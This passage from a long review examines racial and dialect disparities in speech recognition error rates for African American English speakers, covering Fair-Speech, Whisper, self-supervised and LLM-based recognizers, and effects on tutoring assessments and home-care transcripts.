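The order of the types also depended on which recordings were tested. On a test set with about half of the speech, the supervised model's error rate was lower for type V (11.0%) than for type III (12.4%), the reverse of their order in the full collection. Further training on 248 hours of Casual Conversations lowered error rates for every type but left the relative gap about the same, at 33% compared with 30% before.

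These results give little information about AAE. Many Black Americans have medium or light skin, and many people with dark skin, such as immigrants from South India, do not speak AAE. If a third of the speakers with skin types V and VI used AAE and had error rates 9 points higher than everyone else's, the average for those types would rise by only 3 points. Small differences by skin tone are compatible with a much larger gap for AAE speakers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues call skin tone a "suboptimal" measure for speech and used it because the labels already existed.

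### Voice commands in Fair-Speech

Meta's later collection, Fair-Speech, includes participants' self-reported ethnicity. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes about 26,500 recordings by 593 paid participants in the United States, of whom 180 identified as Black or African American and 124 as white. Participants used mobile devices to record themselves giving commands to a voice assistant. They chose their own words in response to prompts, such as how they would search for a song or arrange to meet friends.

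The researchers tested two Meta models, trained on social media videos as before, and two sizes of Whisper:

| Model | Black participants | White participants | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, supervised | 14.2% | 6.3% | 7.9 | 2.3 |
| Video, semi-supervised | 4.9% | 4.0% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Whisper small | 17.0% | 4.5% | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 9.5% | 4.0% | 5.6 | 2.4 |

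With three of the four models, Black participants had the highest error rate of the seven ethnic groups. With the fourth, the semi-supervised one, Hispanic participants had the highest rate, at 5.1%. That model was trained on far more data than the supervised model but also had about six times as many parameters, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the data.

Self-reported ethnicity is a better label for this purpose than skin tone or a coder's impression, but it still does not measure dialect. The recordings average only about seven seconds, which gives speakers less opportunity to use AAE grammar than an interview does. Three of the four models still had large gaps, so the gaps are not limited to CORAAL or to old tapes.

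### A separate term for each speaker

A few people can dominate a group's error rate if they talk a lot or are unusually hard to recognize. Liu, Veliche and Peng, in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, proposed a mixed-effects Poisson regression to deal with this. A Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible number of errors in an utterance, based on the expected number, λ. For utterance j by speaker i, who belongs to group g, the model is

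log(λᵢⱼ) = log(Nᵢⱼ) + μ_g + rᵢ + θ·xᵢⱼ

N is the number of words in the reference transcript, μ describes the group and r describes the individual speaker. The last term adjusts for any other variable the researchers include, such as age (x), and θ is the size of its effect. The researchers assume that the speakers' r values follow a bell curve centered on zero and estimate its width from the data.

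Without the last term, the expected number of errors is N × e^μ × e^r. If a group's typical error rate is 0.05, a typical speaker (r = 0) will have 0.5 expected errors in ten words. A speaker with an r of 0.4 will have about 0.75, because e^0.4 is about 1.5.

Suppose nine people in a group each say 1,000 words, with 50 errors each, and a tenth says 11,000 words, with 2,200 errors. The error rate across all the words is 13%, although nine of the ten people have a rate of 5%. The regression attributes most of the tenth person's errors to that person's own r and estimates the group's typical rate at about 6%.

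The speaker term also reduces false positives. Liu, Veliche and Peng simulated two groups with the same true error rate, each with 100 speakers and 5,000 utterances. When error rates varied widely between speakers, the usual method, which ignores which speaker produced each utterance, found a significant difference in 42.6% of the simulations. The regression did so in 5.2%, close to the 5% expected by chance. On real recordings from LibriSpeech, the usual method found that men had significantly lower error rates than women in one test set and significantly higher ones in another. With 40 speakers in one set and 33 in the other, the regression found neither difference significant.

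Veliche and colleagues applied the method to their semi-supervised model and found that the error rate for white participants was about half that for Black participants (ratio 0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.57). But the same model's raw error rates, 4.0% for white participants and 4.9% for Black participants, give a ratio of 0.82, and the paper does not explain the difference. A few white participants may have had very high error rates, which would raise the raw average more than the estimate for a typical speaker. Until someone checks, either figure could be misleading.

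The researchers also left the adjustment term out of the regression and ran it separately for ethnicity, gender and age, so the estimate for ethnicity does not account for Black participants more often being men. Whisper large-v2's error rate was 7.9% for men and 3.9% for women, so gender could explain part of the race gap, or race could explain part of the gender gap.

### Comparing people who differ only in ethnicity

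In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron and colleagues ran Whisper medium and two other open models on Fair-Speech and compared groups that matched on every recorded characteristic except one. For example, they compared Black women with white women of the same age group, income bracket and first language. They averaged each person's error rates before averaging across the group, so that people with more recordings didn't count more.

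The differences by age and gender disappeared, but Black participants still had higher error rates than average and white participants lower ones. In the raw data, Whisper large-v2 had a higher error rate for native English speakers (6.1%) than for non-native speakers (3.8%). Herron and colleagues' analysis explained this odd result. They found that among native speakers, only the Black participants were harder for the systems to recognize than non-native speakers were.

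They conclude that recognition was worse for Black speakers in every combination of gender, age group and income bracket. The data are too thin to support this for each combination separately, though the overall pattern is more convincing. By their own calculation, detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take about 35 speakers per group. Two genders, four age groups and three income brackets make 24 combinations, with fewer than eight Black participants in each, on average.

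Regional differences could still account for some of the gap. Veliche and colleagues call one of their categories "geographic variation", but its three groups are income brackets, so matching on it does not ensure that the Black and white participants came from the same part of the country. The interviews in the five-company study had the same weakness.

### Scoring choices that change the result

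Two teams found very different racial gaps for Whisper small on Fair-Speech. Veliche and colleagues found error rates of 17.0% for Black participants and 4.5% for white participants, a ratio of 3.8. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* reports 18.6% and 10.5%, a ratio of 1.8. The two studies differ mainly in the rate for white participants. The second study also has a higher rate for participants aged 46 to 65, at 12.8% compared with 5.1%, so a particular set of recordings may explain both differences, perhaps because the teams cleaned the text differently.

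In the later paper, Black participants had the highest error rate with all nine models, and their gap with white participants was significant for eight. The exception was Whisper large-v3, with error rates of 10.2% for Black participants and 9.4% for white participants. The paper presents this as a real narrowing of the gap, but if something in the scoring inflated the white participants' rate, the real gap may be much larger. The paper also says that all participants read the same sentences, but they worded their own commands, so differences in wording could contribute to the gaps.

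*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes three common weaknesses in such tests. In October 2023, the researchers ran interviews with people with aphasia and a control group through six companies' systems. Their results illustrate the weaknesses but don't measure them for AAE.

One weakness is cleaning the text in only one way before scoring. On speakers with aphasia, Whisper was significantly more accurate than Amazon's system when researchers cleaned the text lightly, but significantly less accurate when they also removed fillers, word fragments and repetitions. All six people with aphasia they surveyed preferred the most heavily cleaned transcript because it best matched what they had meant. A similar survey of AAE speakers could show whether they want a transcript to keep "he a pastor" or add the "is".

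Tests also tend to compare groups that are too broad. The average error rate was 0.07 for the control group, 0.13 for people with fluent aphasia and 0.21 for those with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to produce words. A single average for aphasia would not describe either subgroup well, just as the 2020 average for Black speakers did not describe those in Princeville or Rochester well.

The third weakness is relying on word error rate alone. This metric does not account for meaning or distinguish ordinary mistakes from hallucinations, in which a system transcribes phrases nobody said. Mei and colleagues confirmed 56 hallucinations, all by Whisper, 53 of them in transcripts of people with aphasia.

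Combining accuracy and fairness into one score can create new problems. *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (Rai, Rahangdale et al., 2025) ranks models on a tenth of Fair-Speech with a version of the Poisson regression. Its formula gives the group with the lowest error rate 100 points and the group with the highest 0, however close the two are. With two groups of equal size, a model scores 50 whether their error rates are 5.0% and 5.1% or 5% and 20%. The formula then lowers the score according to how statistically significant the difference is, which depends on the number of recordings as well as the size of the gap. The error rates for each group are much more informative than this ranking.

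Mei and colleagues included race in their regression, although it was not what they set out to study. Across the six systems, African American speakers' error rates were 4.9 points higher than white speakers', after adjustment for aphasia, age, gender, education, background noise, pauses and recording length. The interviews were unrehearsed and included tasks such as describing a picture, so they are closer to everyday speech than TED talks are. But the estimate combines people with and without aphasia, and the collection does not systematically record dialect, so AAE could account for nearly all of the gap or very little of it.

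## Newer speech models

Error rates on AAE have fallen considerably since the 2020 test, in which five companies' systems averaged 35% for Black speakers. OpenAI later reported 16.2% on CORAAL for Whisper large-v2. Google's Universal Speech Model, which was trained on 12 million hours of YouTube audio, reached 11.2%, according to *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*. The teams used different clips and cleaned the text differently, so these figures are only a rough guide to progress. They also cover only Black speakers, so they don't show whether the gap between Black and white speakers has narrowed.

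### Falling errors and a rising ratio

Suppose an old system gets 40 of every 100 words wrong for AAE speakers and 20 for mainstream speakers, and a new one gets 15 and 5 wrong:

| | AAE speakers | Mainstream speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 40% | 20% | 20 | 2 |
| New system | 15% | 5% | 10 | 3 |

The error rate fell by 25 percentage points for AAE speakers and by 15 for mainstream speakers, which halved the gap between them. But the ratio of the AAE error rate to the mainstream rate rose from 2 to 3, because the AAE rate fell by only 62.5% while the mainstream rate fell by 75%. A company could truthfully advertise that it had halved the disparity, even though the ratio had grown by half.

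The AAE error rate is the best guide to whether an AAE speaker can use the transcript. The gap in points shows how many more words per hundred that speaker has to correct than a mainstream speaker does. The ratio of error rates shows whether both groups' errors have fallen in proportion, but a ratio of accuracy rates can give a different result. In the example, mainstream speakers' accuracy was 1.33 times AAE speakers' with the old system (80% and 60%) and 1.12 times with the new one (95% and 85%), so the disparity shrank by that measure.

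The ratio between groups' error rates can also improve because a system got worse for everyone. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* tested nine models on Fair-Speech, Meta's collection of voice commands, with 30% of the audio blanked out. For every model, the ratio between the highest and lowest error rates among ethnic groups fell to between 0.36 and 0.79 times its earlier value, though no group benefited.

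### Four self-supervised models

In their 2024 paper on self-supervised models, Kalvin Chang and colleagues tested whether training on large amounts of untranscribed audio had closed the gap. They used four models from 2020 and 2021, each with about 317 million parameters. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were trained on audiobooks. WavLM was trained on audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube and European Parliament recordings, and XLS-R on speech in more than 100 languages.

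The researchers left each pre-trained model unchanged and trained a small recognizer on top of it, using 100 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks. For comparison, they trained a similar recognizer on ordinary acoustic measurements instead of a pre-trained model. None of the five was trained on transcribed AAE or used a separate language model.

The Black speakers came from the three CORAAL sites used in the 2020 test. The white speakers came from the Nationwide Speech Project, which interviewed people aged 18 to 25 from six dialect regions of the United States. The researchers matched clips by speaker age, speaker gender and clip length, which left 922 clips from each collection.

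| Model | LibriSpeech | CORAAL | White speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | 18.2% | 74.8% | 65.3% | 9.5 | 1.15 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5.8% | 52.8% | 37.2% | 15.6 | 1.42 |
| XLS-R | 6.8% | 52.7% | 39.0% | 13.7 | 1.35 |
| HuBERT | 4.0% | 43.7% | 29.8% | 13.9 | 1.47 |
| WavLM | 3.4% | 28.1% | 21.3% | 6.8 | 1.32 |

Pre-training cut errors by similar amounts for both groups, on average 30.5 points for Black speakers and 33.5 for white speakers. But the average gap grew from 9.5 to 12.5 points, and the ratio of error rates rose from 1.15 to 1.39. The gap was smaller without pre-training mainly because that recognizer performed very poorly for both groups.

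WavLM's results make the overall conclusion less pessimistic. It had a lower error rate on CORAAL than wav2vec 2.0, and both the gap and the ratio were smaller. Its more varied training audio may be the reason, but its training method also differed, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

The white speakers in this study came from across the country, not only from California. The largest difference between any two of their regions was 7 points, and the largest between any two CORAAL sites was 6.2 points. Regional accent alone is therefore unlikely to explain the average gap of 12.5 points. This also makes it less likely that the 2020 gap was only regional.

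Recording quality is a bigger problem. The Nationwide Speech Project recorded its speakers in a sound-attenuated booth. One program that estimates sound quality on a scale from 1 to 5 gave the matched clips an average of 3.00 for white speakers and 2.29 for Black speakers. A second program found a smaller difference, 3.66 and 3.45. The matching was also imperfect, since the Black speakers in the matched clips averaged about 25 years old and the white speakers about 19.

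Chang and colleagues also ran the models on the 150 clips in which a linguist had counted AAE features for the 2020 study. The error rate rose by about 8 to 11 percentage points with each additional feature per ten words. The correlations between feature density and error rate ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, compared with 0.74 for the commercial systems in 2020. As in the original study, Princeville's cassette recordings could explain some of this association.

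Many of the errors were phonetic spellings of what the speaker had said. Together, the four models wrote "is" for "it's" 461 times, "an" for "and" 207 times and "dat" for "that" 69 times. They also added an "-s" that was not in the transcript 1,268 times in CORAAL and 711 times in the white speakers' interviews, which is about 1.5 times as often in CORAAL after adjusting for the greater length of its clips. AAE speakers sometimes leave out this ending, and the models probably added it in some of those cases. A language model could correct "dat" to "that" but might add even more "-s" endings.

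### Dialect and gender on podcasts

Harris, Mgbahurike and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Gender and Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, took about 13 hours of audio from a source other than CORAAL, a collection of Spotify podcasts. They searched titles and descriptions for terms such as "black women", used one episode per show, and paid three annotators, two of whom spoke AAE, to identify the dialects and correct the transcripts. The AAE portion has about two and a half hours of speech from 10 people, and the mainstream portion about ten hours from 52.

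The researchers tested eight open models, then compared men and women within each dialect. The error rates, in percent, were:

| Model | AAE | Mainstream | AAE men | AAE women | Mainstream men | Mainstream women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny, multilingual | 55.9 | 44.7 | 97.2 | 52.5 | 33.0 | 46.9 |
| Whisper tiny, English | 81.6 | 24.3 | 38.0 | 20.7 | 18.9 | 23.1 |
| Whisper base | 37.4 | 23.2 | 33.0 | 21.8 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
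| Whisper small | 20.8 | 22.4 | 31.0 | 18.9 | 17.3 | 20.2 |
| Whisper medium | 22.4 | 20.5 | 35.3 | 16.6 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| HuBERT large | 39.6 | 29.7 | 57.5 | 31.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.3 | 36.8 | 65.5 | 44.1 | 29.4 | 39.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Conformer | 38.8 | 29.1 | 56.4 | 31.0 | 22.8 | 31.5 |

The paper reports consistently lower error rates for mainstream English, but Whisper small did slightly better on AAE. With Whisper medium, the gap was 1.9 points and not statistically significant. Based on the dialect averages alone, the disparity was almost gone in the two largest Whisper models tested.

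The gap between AAE and mainstream speakers differed by gender. Whisper medium's error rate was 17.4 points higher for AAE-speaking men than for mainstream-speaking men, or about twice as high. For women, it was 3.4 points lower for AAE speakers. All eight models did worse on men than on women among AAE speakers, but better on men among mainstream speakers.

Some of this may reflect how much AAE each group used. The annotators found code-switching between AAE and mainstream English in 87% of the samples with AAE-speaking women and in none of those with men. Harris and colleagues say that error rates remained much lower even for women who did not switch, but there were too few speakers to rule out differences between individuals or microphones.

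Hallucinations also make the averages unstable. The English version of Whisper tiny had an overall error rate of 81.6% on AAE, higher than its rate for either men or women. If both tables are right, the podcasts featuring both men and women, which the gender comparison excluded, must have had extremely high error rates. Whisper tiny sometimes repeated a phrase dozens of times, and a few such loops could explain those rates. The transcripts may also favor Whisper models, because the annotators started from Whisper tiny's drafts and any errors they missed stayed in the reference transcripts.

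Harris and colleagues repeated the test on 800 CORAAL clips, 100 from each part of the corpus. The English Whisper models' error rates fell as model size increased, from 34.3% for tiny to 29.0% for base, 18.9% for small and 17.8% for medium. All eight models had higher error rates for men, by about 5 to 10 points, which agrees with the 2020 result for Black speakers. This larger sample is better evidence of a gender difference than the ten podcast speakers, but it doesn't measure a race gap. Whisper medium did better on CORAAL than on the mainstream podcasts.

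### Recognizers built on large language models

Some newer recognizers pass the audio to a large language model that has already learned from text. Because most of that text is in mainstream English, the model might be more inclined to "correct" AAE. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* tested this in April 2026 with five recognizers of this type, three Whisper models and wav2vec 2.0. Fair-Speech records ethnicity and not dialect, so these are race gaps:

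| Model | Black participants | White participants | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Whisper medium | 12.4% | 9.8% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 11.0% | 3.0% | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 6.8 | 2.4 |
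| Granite Speech 2B | 13.4% | 10.0% | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Granite Speech 8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 | 1.6 |

Replacing wav2vec 2.0 with the larger Qwen3 would cut the error rate by about 80% for Black participants and almost 90% for white participants. The gap between the two rates would shrink by nearly two-thirds, but Black participants' error rate would go from 1.6 to 3.0 times that of white participants.

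In the Whisper and Qwen3 families, larger models had a lower error rate for Black participants and a smaller gap and ratio. In the Granite family, the larger model made fewer errors on both groups but had a larger gap and ratio. The larger Qwen3 model had a lower error rate for Black participants than Whisper large-v3, even though its gap was about seven times as large.

The paper concludes that large language models do not amplify racial bias, but it measures bias as the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest. For Whisper, Asian participants had the lowest error rate. The ratios between Black and white participants are 1.1 to 1.8 for Whisper and 1.3 to 3.7 for the five newer recognizers, which suggests the opposite conclusion.

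Both conclusions are uncertain because the paper's Whisper error rates for white participants are much higher than those Meta found and may be wrong. Those rates also barely changed with model size, which adds to the doubt. If Whisper large-v3's true rate for white participants were about 4%, as Meta found for large-v2, its gap would be about 6 points and its ratio about 2.5, close to the larger Qwen3's.

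### Sixteen systems and other accents

Tracking a gap over time requires testing old and new systems on the same recordings. In *Connecting the Dots* (2026), Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech to Google's Chirp 3 and Meta's Omnilingual, on eight datasets drawn from four collections of speech.

None of the datasets covers AAE. Most of the speakers learned English as a second language, and one dataset covers regional accents of Britain and Ireland. The study's findings therefore apply to AAE only by analogy, although researchers writing about AAE have cited it.

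For each dataset, the researchers subtracted the error rate for a standard accent from the rate for the accent with the highest average errors, then checked whether this gap in percentage points tended to shrink with each release. It reliably did so in only two datasets, the British and Irish one (a rank correlation of −0.75 between release order and gap) and one of second-language speakers reading aloud (−0.60). In the British and Irish dataset, the gap had been growing again since the thirteenth system, and the newest system's gap of 9.2 points was about the average for the whole period.

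The other six results do not show that gaps stayed the same. With 16 systems, a correlation must reach about −0.5 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a gradual decline. The systems also had different purposes. Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages, and its error rate on one accent was 65 points higher than that of the system released before it. In one dataset, the mainstream American comparison was a single recording of one of the researchers.

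Progress was uneven. When a newer system did worse than an older one, the average decline was larger for the minority accent than for the standard accent in all eight datasets, and significantly so in six. Metzger and colleagues attribute this to what developers test. Of 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports, only 12 used data chosen with accents in mind. A developer who always tests mainstream English will notice a decline there and can fix it before release. Declines could also be larger for AAE if developers don't test it, but the study has no data on whether this happens.

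Roll and Graham, in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), report that disparities widen as models improve. They tested ten models on native and second-language speakers, again with no separate results for AAE. Second-language speakers' error rate was 243.6% higher than native speakers' with Whisper tiny and 504.0% higher with Whisper medium.

These percentages are ratios in another form, and the gap in points moved in the opposite direction. The clearest comparison is the Speech Accent Archive, where everyone reads the same 69-word passage:

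| Model | Native speakers | Second-language speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 3.6% | 11.9% | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Whisper medium | 1.0% | 4.6% | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Whisper large | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 | 4.7 |

Whisper tiny averaged about eight errors per reading of the passage for second-language speakers and two or three for native speakers. Whisper medium averaged about three and less than one. The difference between the groups fell from almost six errors per reading to between two and three. When native speakers average less than one error per reading, even a small further improvement for them can sharply raise the ratio between the two groups' error counts.

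### Current commercial services

As of early December 2026, nobody had published a repeat of the 2020 test on the current systems of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, using comparable interviews with Black and white speakers. Later comparisons of commercial services do not fill this gap. Scott and colleagues tested systems from four of these companies in 2022 and describe their results as a snapshot of that time. Mei and colleagues tested six companies' systems in October 2023, but their study was designed to measure errors on the speech of people with aphasia.

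*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used ranking of speech recognizers that now uses recordings from CORAAL. By March 2026 the ranking covered 86 systems, including commercial services from Google, ElevenLabs, AssemblyAI, Rev AI, Speechmatics and Zoom. It did not include Amazon's or Apple's commercial services or Microsoft's cloud service. The ranking for long recordings combines CORAAL with two sets of company earnings calls and a set of TED talks. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had the lowest average error rate, 7.3%, compared with 11.2% for Whisper large-v3 and 13.0% for Google's Chirp.

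An average over four datasets is a poor measure of a system's accuracy on AAE. A system could average 7.3% with error rates of 14% on CORAAL and 5% on each of the others. The paper reports only averages, though users can sort the online ranking by dataset. A separate CORAAL score would give the error rate for AAE speakers, but the other scores cannot serve as the white comparison group because earnings calls and TED talks differ from interviews in much more than the speakers' race.

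Akomoize, Aryal and Washington (2026) at Howard University are testing Whisper, Amazon Transcribe and Deepgram on more than 200 hours of AAE speakers answering questions. In a short preliminary report, *ASR Benchmarking for AAVE*, they say that several commercial systems had higher error rates on this speech than on general benchmarks, but they give no figures. The difference is not necessarily due to dialect, because many benchmarks use careful or scripted speech. For example, the two Kaldi systems that Mojarad and Tang tested had error rates above 55% on CORAAL, compared with 16% to 23% on a benchmark of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos, but they would probably also have had higher error rates on casual interviews with white speakers than on that benchmark.

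Other recent audits cover newer commercial models but do not compare Black and white speakers:

- Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft on people in the United States saying street names. The average error rate was 44%, so low error rates on standard benchmarks do not guarantee good results on short, important phrases. Their abstract compares speakers by primary language.
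- *AHELM* (2025) compares men and women on models including OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe and Google's Gemini. On LibriSpeech, GPT-4o Transcribe had no significant gender difference, while the smaller GPT-4o Mini Transcribe was more accurate for men.
- Schlosser (2026), in *Accent bias*, reports on a University of Washington study in which Google and OpenAI models scored speakers reading the same script. They gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers. This is a test of how models judge people, not of how accurately they transcribe them.

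None of these audits gives an error rate on AAE for a chatbot's voice mode. A good transcription score would not show that a voice mode works well for AAE speakers, since the voice mode may respond to the audio directly, without producing a transcript that a researcher can score.

Outsiders would have difficulty repeating the 2020 test exactly because they do not have the recordings of white Californians. CORAAL is public, so newer systems may have been trained on the interviews that a repeat would use. Srivastav and colleagues think CORAAL's license, which forbids commercial use, reduces this risk for commercial services, but they say nobody can fully rule it out. New recordings of Black and white speakers from the same places, made with the same equipment and kept private until the test, would avoid both problems.

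## Effects on tutoring assessments and on users

Other software often processes a transcript before anyone reads it. A program may score an interview answer or search a patient's words for signs of illness, and a recognition error can change the result. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, followed recognition errors from recordings of Black and white tutors through to an automated assessment of their teaching.

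### Errors on tutors' speech

The tutors worked for a nonprofit that provides free math tutoring in low-income US school districts. They taught ninth graders in small groups over video. Whisper large-v2 transcribes the sessions, and a text classifier labels what the tutor does in each utterance. A coach reviews the results and advises the tutor.

Ezema and colleagues began with 164 recordings of 65 tutors. They kept the Black and white tutors who had given their pronouns and their graduation year, which was used as a proxy for age. They then matched utterances on pronouns, graduation year, length and signal-to-noise ratio, using the same statistical method as the 2020 study. This left 6,286 utterances from 18 Black tutors and the same number from 16 white tutors, about 12 hours in all.

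Whisper's WER was 0.48 for Black tutors and 0.39 for white tutors, a gap of 9 points or a ratio of 1.2. Both rates are high partly because the utterances averaged only 3.4 seconds and Whisper sometimes repeats a word many times. To limit the effect of such repetition, the researchers also used the match error rate, which adds the inserted words to the denominator:

MER = (S + D + I) / (N + I)

If someone says "yeah right" and the system inserts three words, the word error rate (WER) is 3/2, or 1.5, but the match error rate (MER), which includes inserted words in the denominator, is 3/5, or 0.6. The average MER was 0.31 for Black tutors and 0.24 for white tutors (p = 0.009).

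The researchers also found 3,042 pairs of short phrases that a Black tutor and a white tutor had both said. They cut each phrase out of its recording and had Whisper transcribe it alone, so the surrounding words could not influence the result. This precaution, which the 2020 study did not take, matters for an end-to-end system. The WER was 0.58 for Black tutors and 0.52 for white tutors. As with the matched phrases in 2020, differences in microphones and rooms could explain some of this gap. The researchers matched the phrases only roughly for noise and did not measure how much AAE the tutors used.

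### From a wrong word to a lower count

The classifier looks for six "talk moves" that education researchers consider good teaching practice, such as asking a student to explain an answer or respond to a classmate's idea. The research team trained it on 11,983 utterances that experts had labeled by reading human transcripts. The team then compared 13 Black and 13 white tutors on 7,292 matched utterances, running the classifier first on the human transcripts and then on Whisper's.

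| | Black tutors | White tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Utterances with a talk move, according to the experts | 27.1% | 23.3% |
| According to the classifier, from human transcripts | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| According to the classifier, from Whisper's transcripts | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| Classifier's F1 score, human transcripts | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Classifier's F1 score, Whisper's transcripts | 0.51 | 0.54 |

An F1 score of 1 would mean that the classifier found every example of a talk move and labeled nothing else as one. Missed examples and false positives lower the score.

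In 1,000 utterances, the experts would credit Black tutors with 271 talk moves and white tutors with 233. The automated system would credit them with 202 and 198. Its count would be 69 lower for Black tutors and 35 lower for white tutors, reducing Black tutors' lead from 38 talk moves to 4.

For example, one of the paper's sample talk moves is "Why could I argue that the slope should be increasing?" Suppose Whisper writes "I could argue that the slope should be increasing." The WER is only 0.2, but the tutor's question has become a statement. The classifier processes each utterance separately, so it can't use a student's explanation in the next line to recover the question, and it would probably find no talk move. Experts found pressing for reasoning in only 0.7% of utterances, an average of one or two per session, so after a single error like this, a coach could conclude that the tutor never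 asked students for their reasoning.

When Whisper's transcripts replaced the human ones, the classifier's F1 score fell by 0.15 for Black tutors and 0.10 for white tutors. The utterances and the classifier stayed the same, which is the best evidence that the transcripts caused the drop. These scores are not very precise, though, because F1 gives every category equal weight, and three of the six talk moves were so rare that there were probably only about 20 examples of each per group.

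The significance tests are less convincing. The odds of a classification error were 1.50 times as high for Black tutors with Whisper's transcripts (p = 0.013) and 1.31 times as high with human transcripts, which was not significant (p = 0.170). Ezema and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias came from Whisper, but they do not report testing the difference between the two ratios, which is small.

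Whether Black tutors in general used more talk moves is also uncertain. The experts' labels showed more for the Black tutors in this sample, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.091), and 26 tutors are too few to be sure. Still, the experts' labels are the best available record of what these tutors did, and the automated system understated the use of talk moves more for the Black tutors.

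The consequences were limited because the nonprofit used the results to coach tutors, not to evaluate them. Only the coaches saw the automated feedback. A school that used such counts to decide whom to rehire could do much more harm, but the study did not test that.

### Fine-tuning Whisper on the tutors

Ezema and colleagues then fine-tuned Whisper on about 8,000 utterances each from Black and white tutors. They describe this in the abstract as fine-tuning on Black speech, but they didn't train separate versions on only Black or only white tutors' speech, so the study can't show how much the Black tutors' recordings contributed.

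On the utterances used to test the classifier, the word error rate fell from 0.44 to 0.35 for Black tutors and from 0.32 to 0.28 for white tutors. The gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 7, and the ratio fell from about 1.4 to 1.25. The classifier's F1 score rose from 0.51 to 0.58 for Black tutors, recovering almost half of the loss from using Whisper's transcripts instead of human ones. The score for white tutors stayed at 0.54.

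The researchers kept the test utterances out of the training data but do not report excluding other speech from the same tutors, so the improvement may be smaller for new tutors. They also do not report how many talk moves the classifier found in the new transcripts, so it is unclear whether the Black tutors' lead returned.

Another approach was to train the classifier on both human and Whisper transcripts so that it could learn to handle transcription errors. The F1 score on Whisper's transcripts rose by only 0.01 for Black tutors and fell by 0.03 for white tutors. The scores became nearly equal, mostly because the classifier got worse for white tutors.

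### Patients talking with nurses at home

For their home-care study, Zolnoori and colleagues recorded visits by nurses from VNS Health, a large nonprofit in New York City. Nurses and patients wore the same type of wireless microphone, so differences in equipment probably don't explain the gap between Black and white patients.

The abstract gives a sample of 16 Black and 19 white patients, but the error rates come from only five of each. The researchers chose the ten longest recordings in which the patient talked a lot and there was little background noise. They transcribed these themselves because professional transcription services had an error rate of 14%. The ten recordings contain 475 utterances by Black patients and 385 by white patients. The median word error rates were:

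| System | Black patients | White patients | Gap in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general service | 50% | 33% | 17 | 0.016 |
| Amazon, medical service | 54% | 37% | 17 | 0.0012 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 75% | 72% | 3 | 0.66 |

A fourth system, wav2vec 2.0, had a median error rate of 91%, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

Whisper's small gap is weak evidence that it recognizes both groups' speech equally well. A separate program assigned words to the patient or the nurse, and a correctly transcribed word counted as an error if it was assigned to the wrong speaker. These speaker errors could hide a difference in how well Whisper recognized the words. Speaker errors were most common in short replies, but utterance length probably does not explain the gaps for Amazon's services, since utterances averaged about 13 words in both groups.

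The p-values appear to treat the 860 utterances as independent, but each group had only five patients, so one or two people whose speech was especially hard to recognize could account for much of a 17-point gap. The study is useful evidence that a gap can occur in ordinary medical conversation, but it is a weak basis for estimating the size of that gap.

The researchers also tested how the errors would affect software that analyzes patients' language. They ran LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as emotion, risk and negation, on human and machine transcripts and compared the results. If emotion words make up 2% of what a patient said but 3% of the machine transcript, the score is 50% too high. For Black patients, both Amazon services produced the largest distortions in the emotion category. The general service exaggerated both positive and negative emotion, more so for Black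 patients than for white ones. It also tended to drop Black patients' negations, and a missing "not" can reverse the meaning of an answer about symptoms.

Although some other kinds of error were more common for Black patients, the services made more errors on names, including drug names such as Tylenol, when white patients said them. But the recordings contained only 21 medical names, too few to support a conclusion about either group.

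Zolnoori and colleagues want to use such recordings to predict which patients are at risk. They warn that transcription errors could lead to misdiagnosis or the wrong medication, but they did not run a prediction model on the machine transcripts or track patients' outcomes.

### A two-week diary study

Studies of users can record problems that a transcript does not show, such as having to repeat a command or avoid one's normal way of speaking. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) asked 30 African Americans to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. Participants recorded short videos, answered questions soon after using a device, and re-created a bad experience. Most of the researchers worked at Google or at dScout, the company whose app the study used for the diaries.

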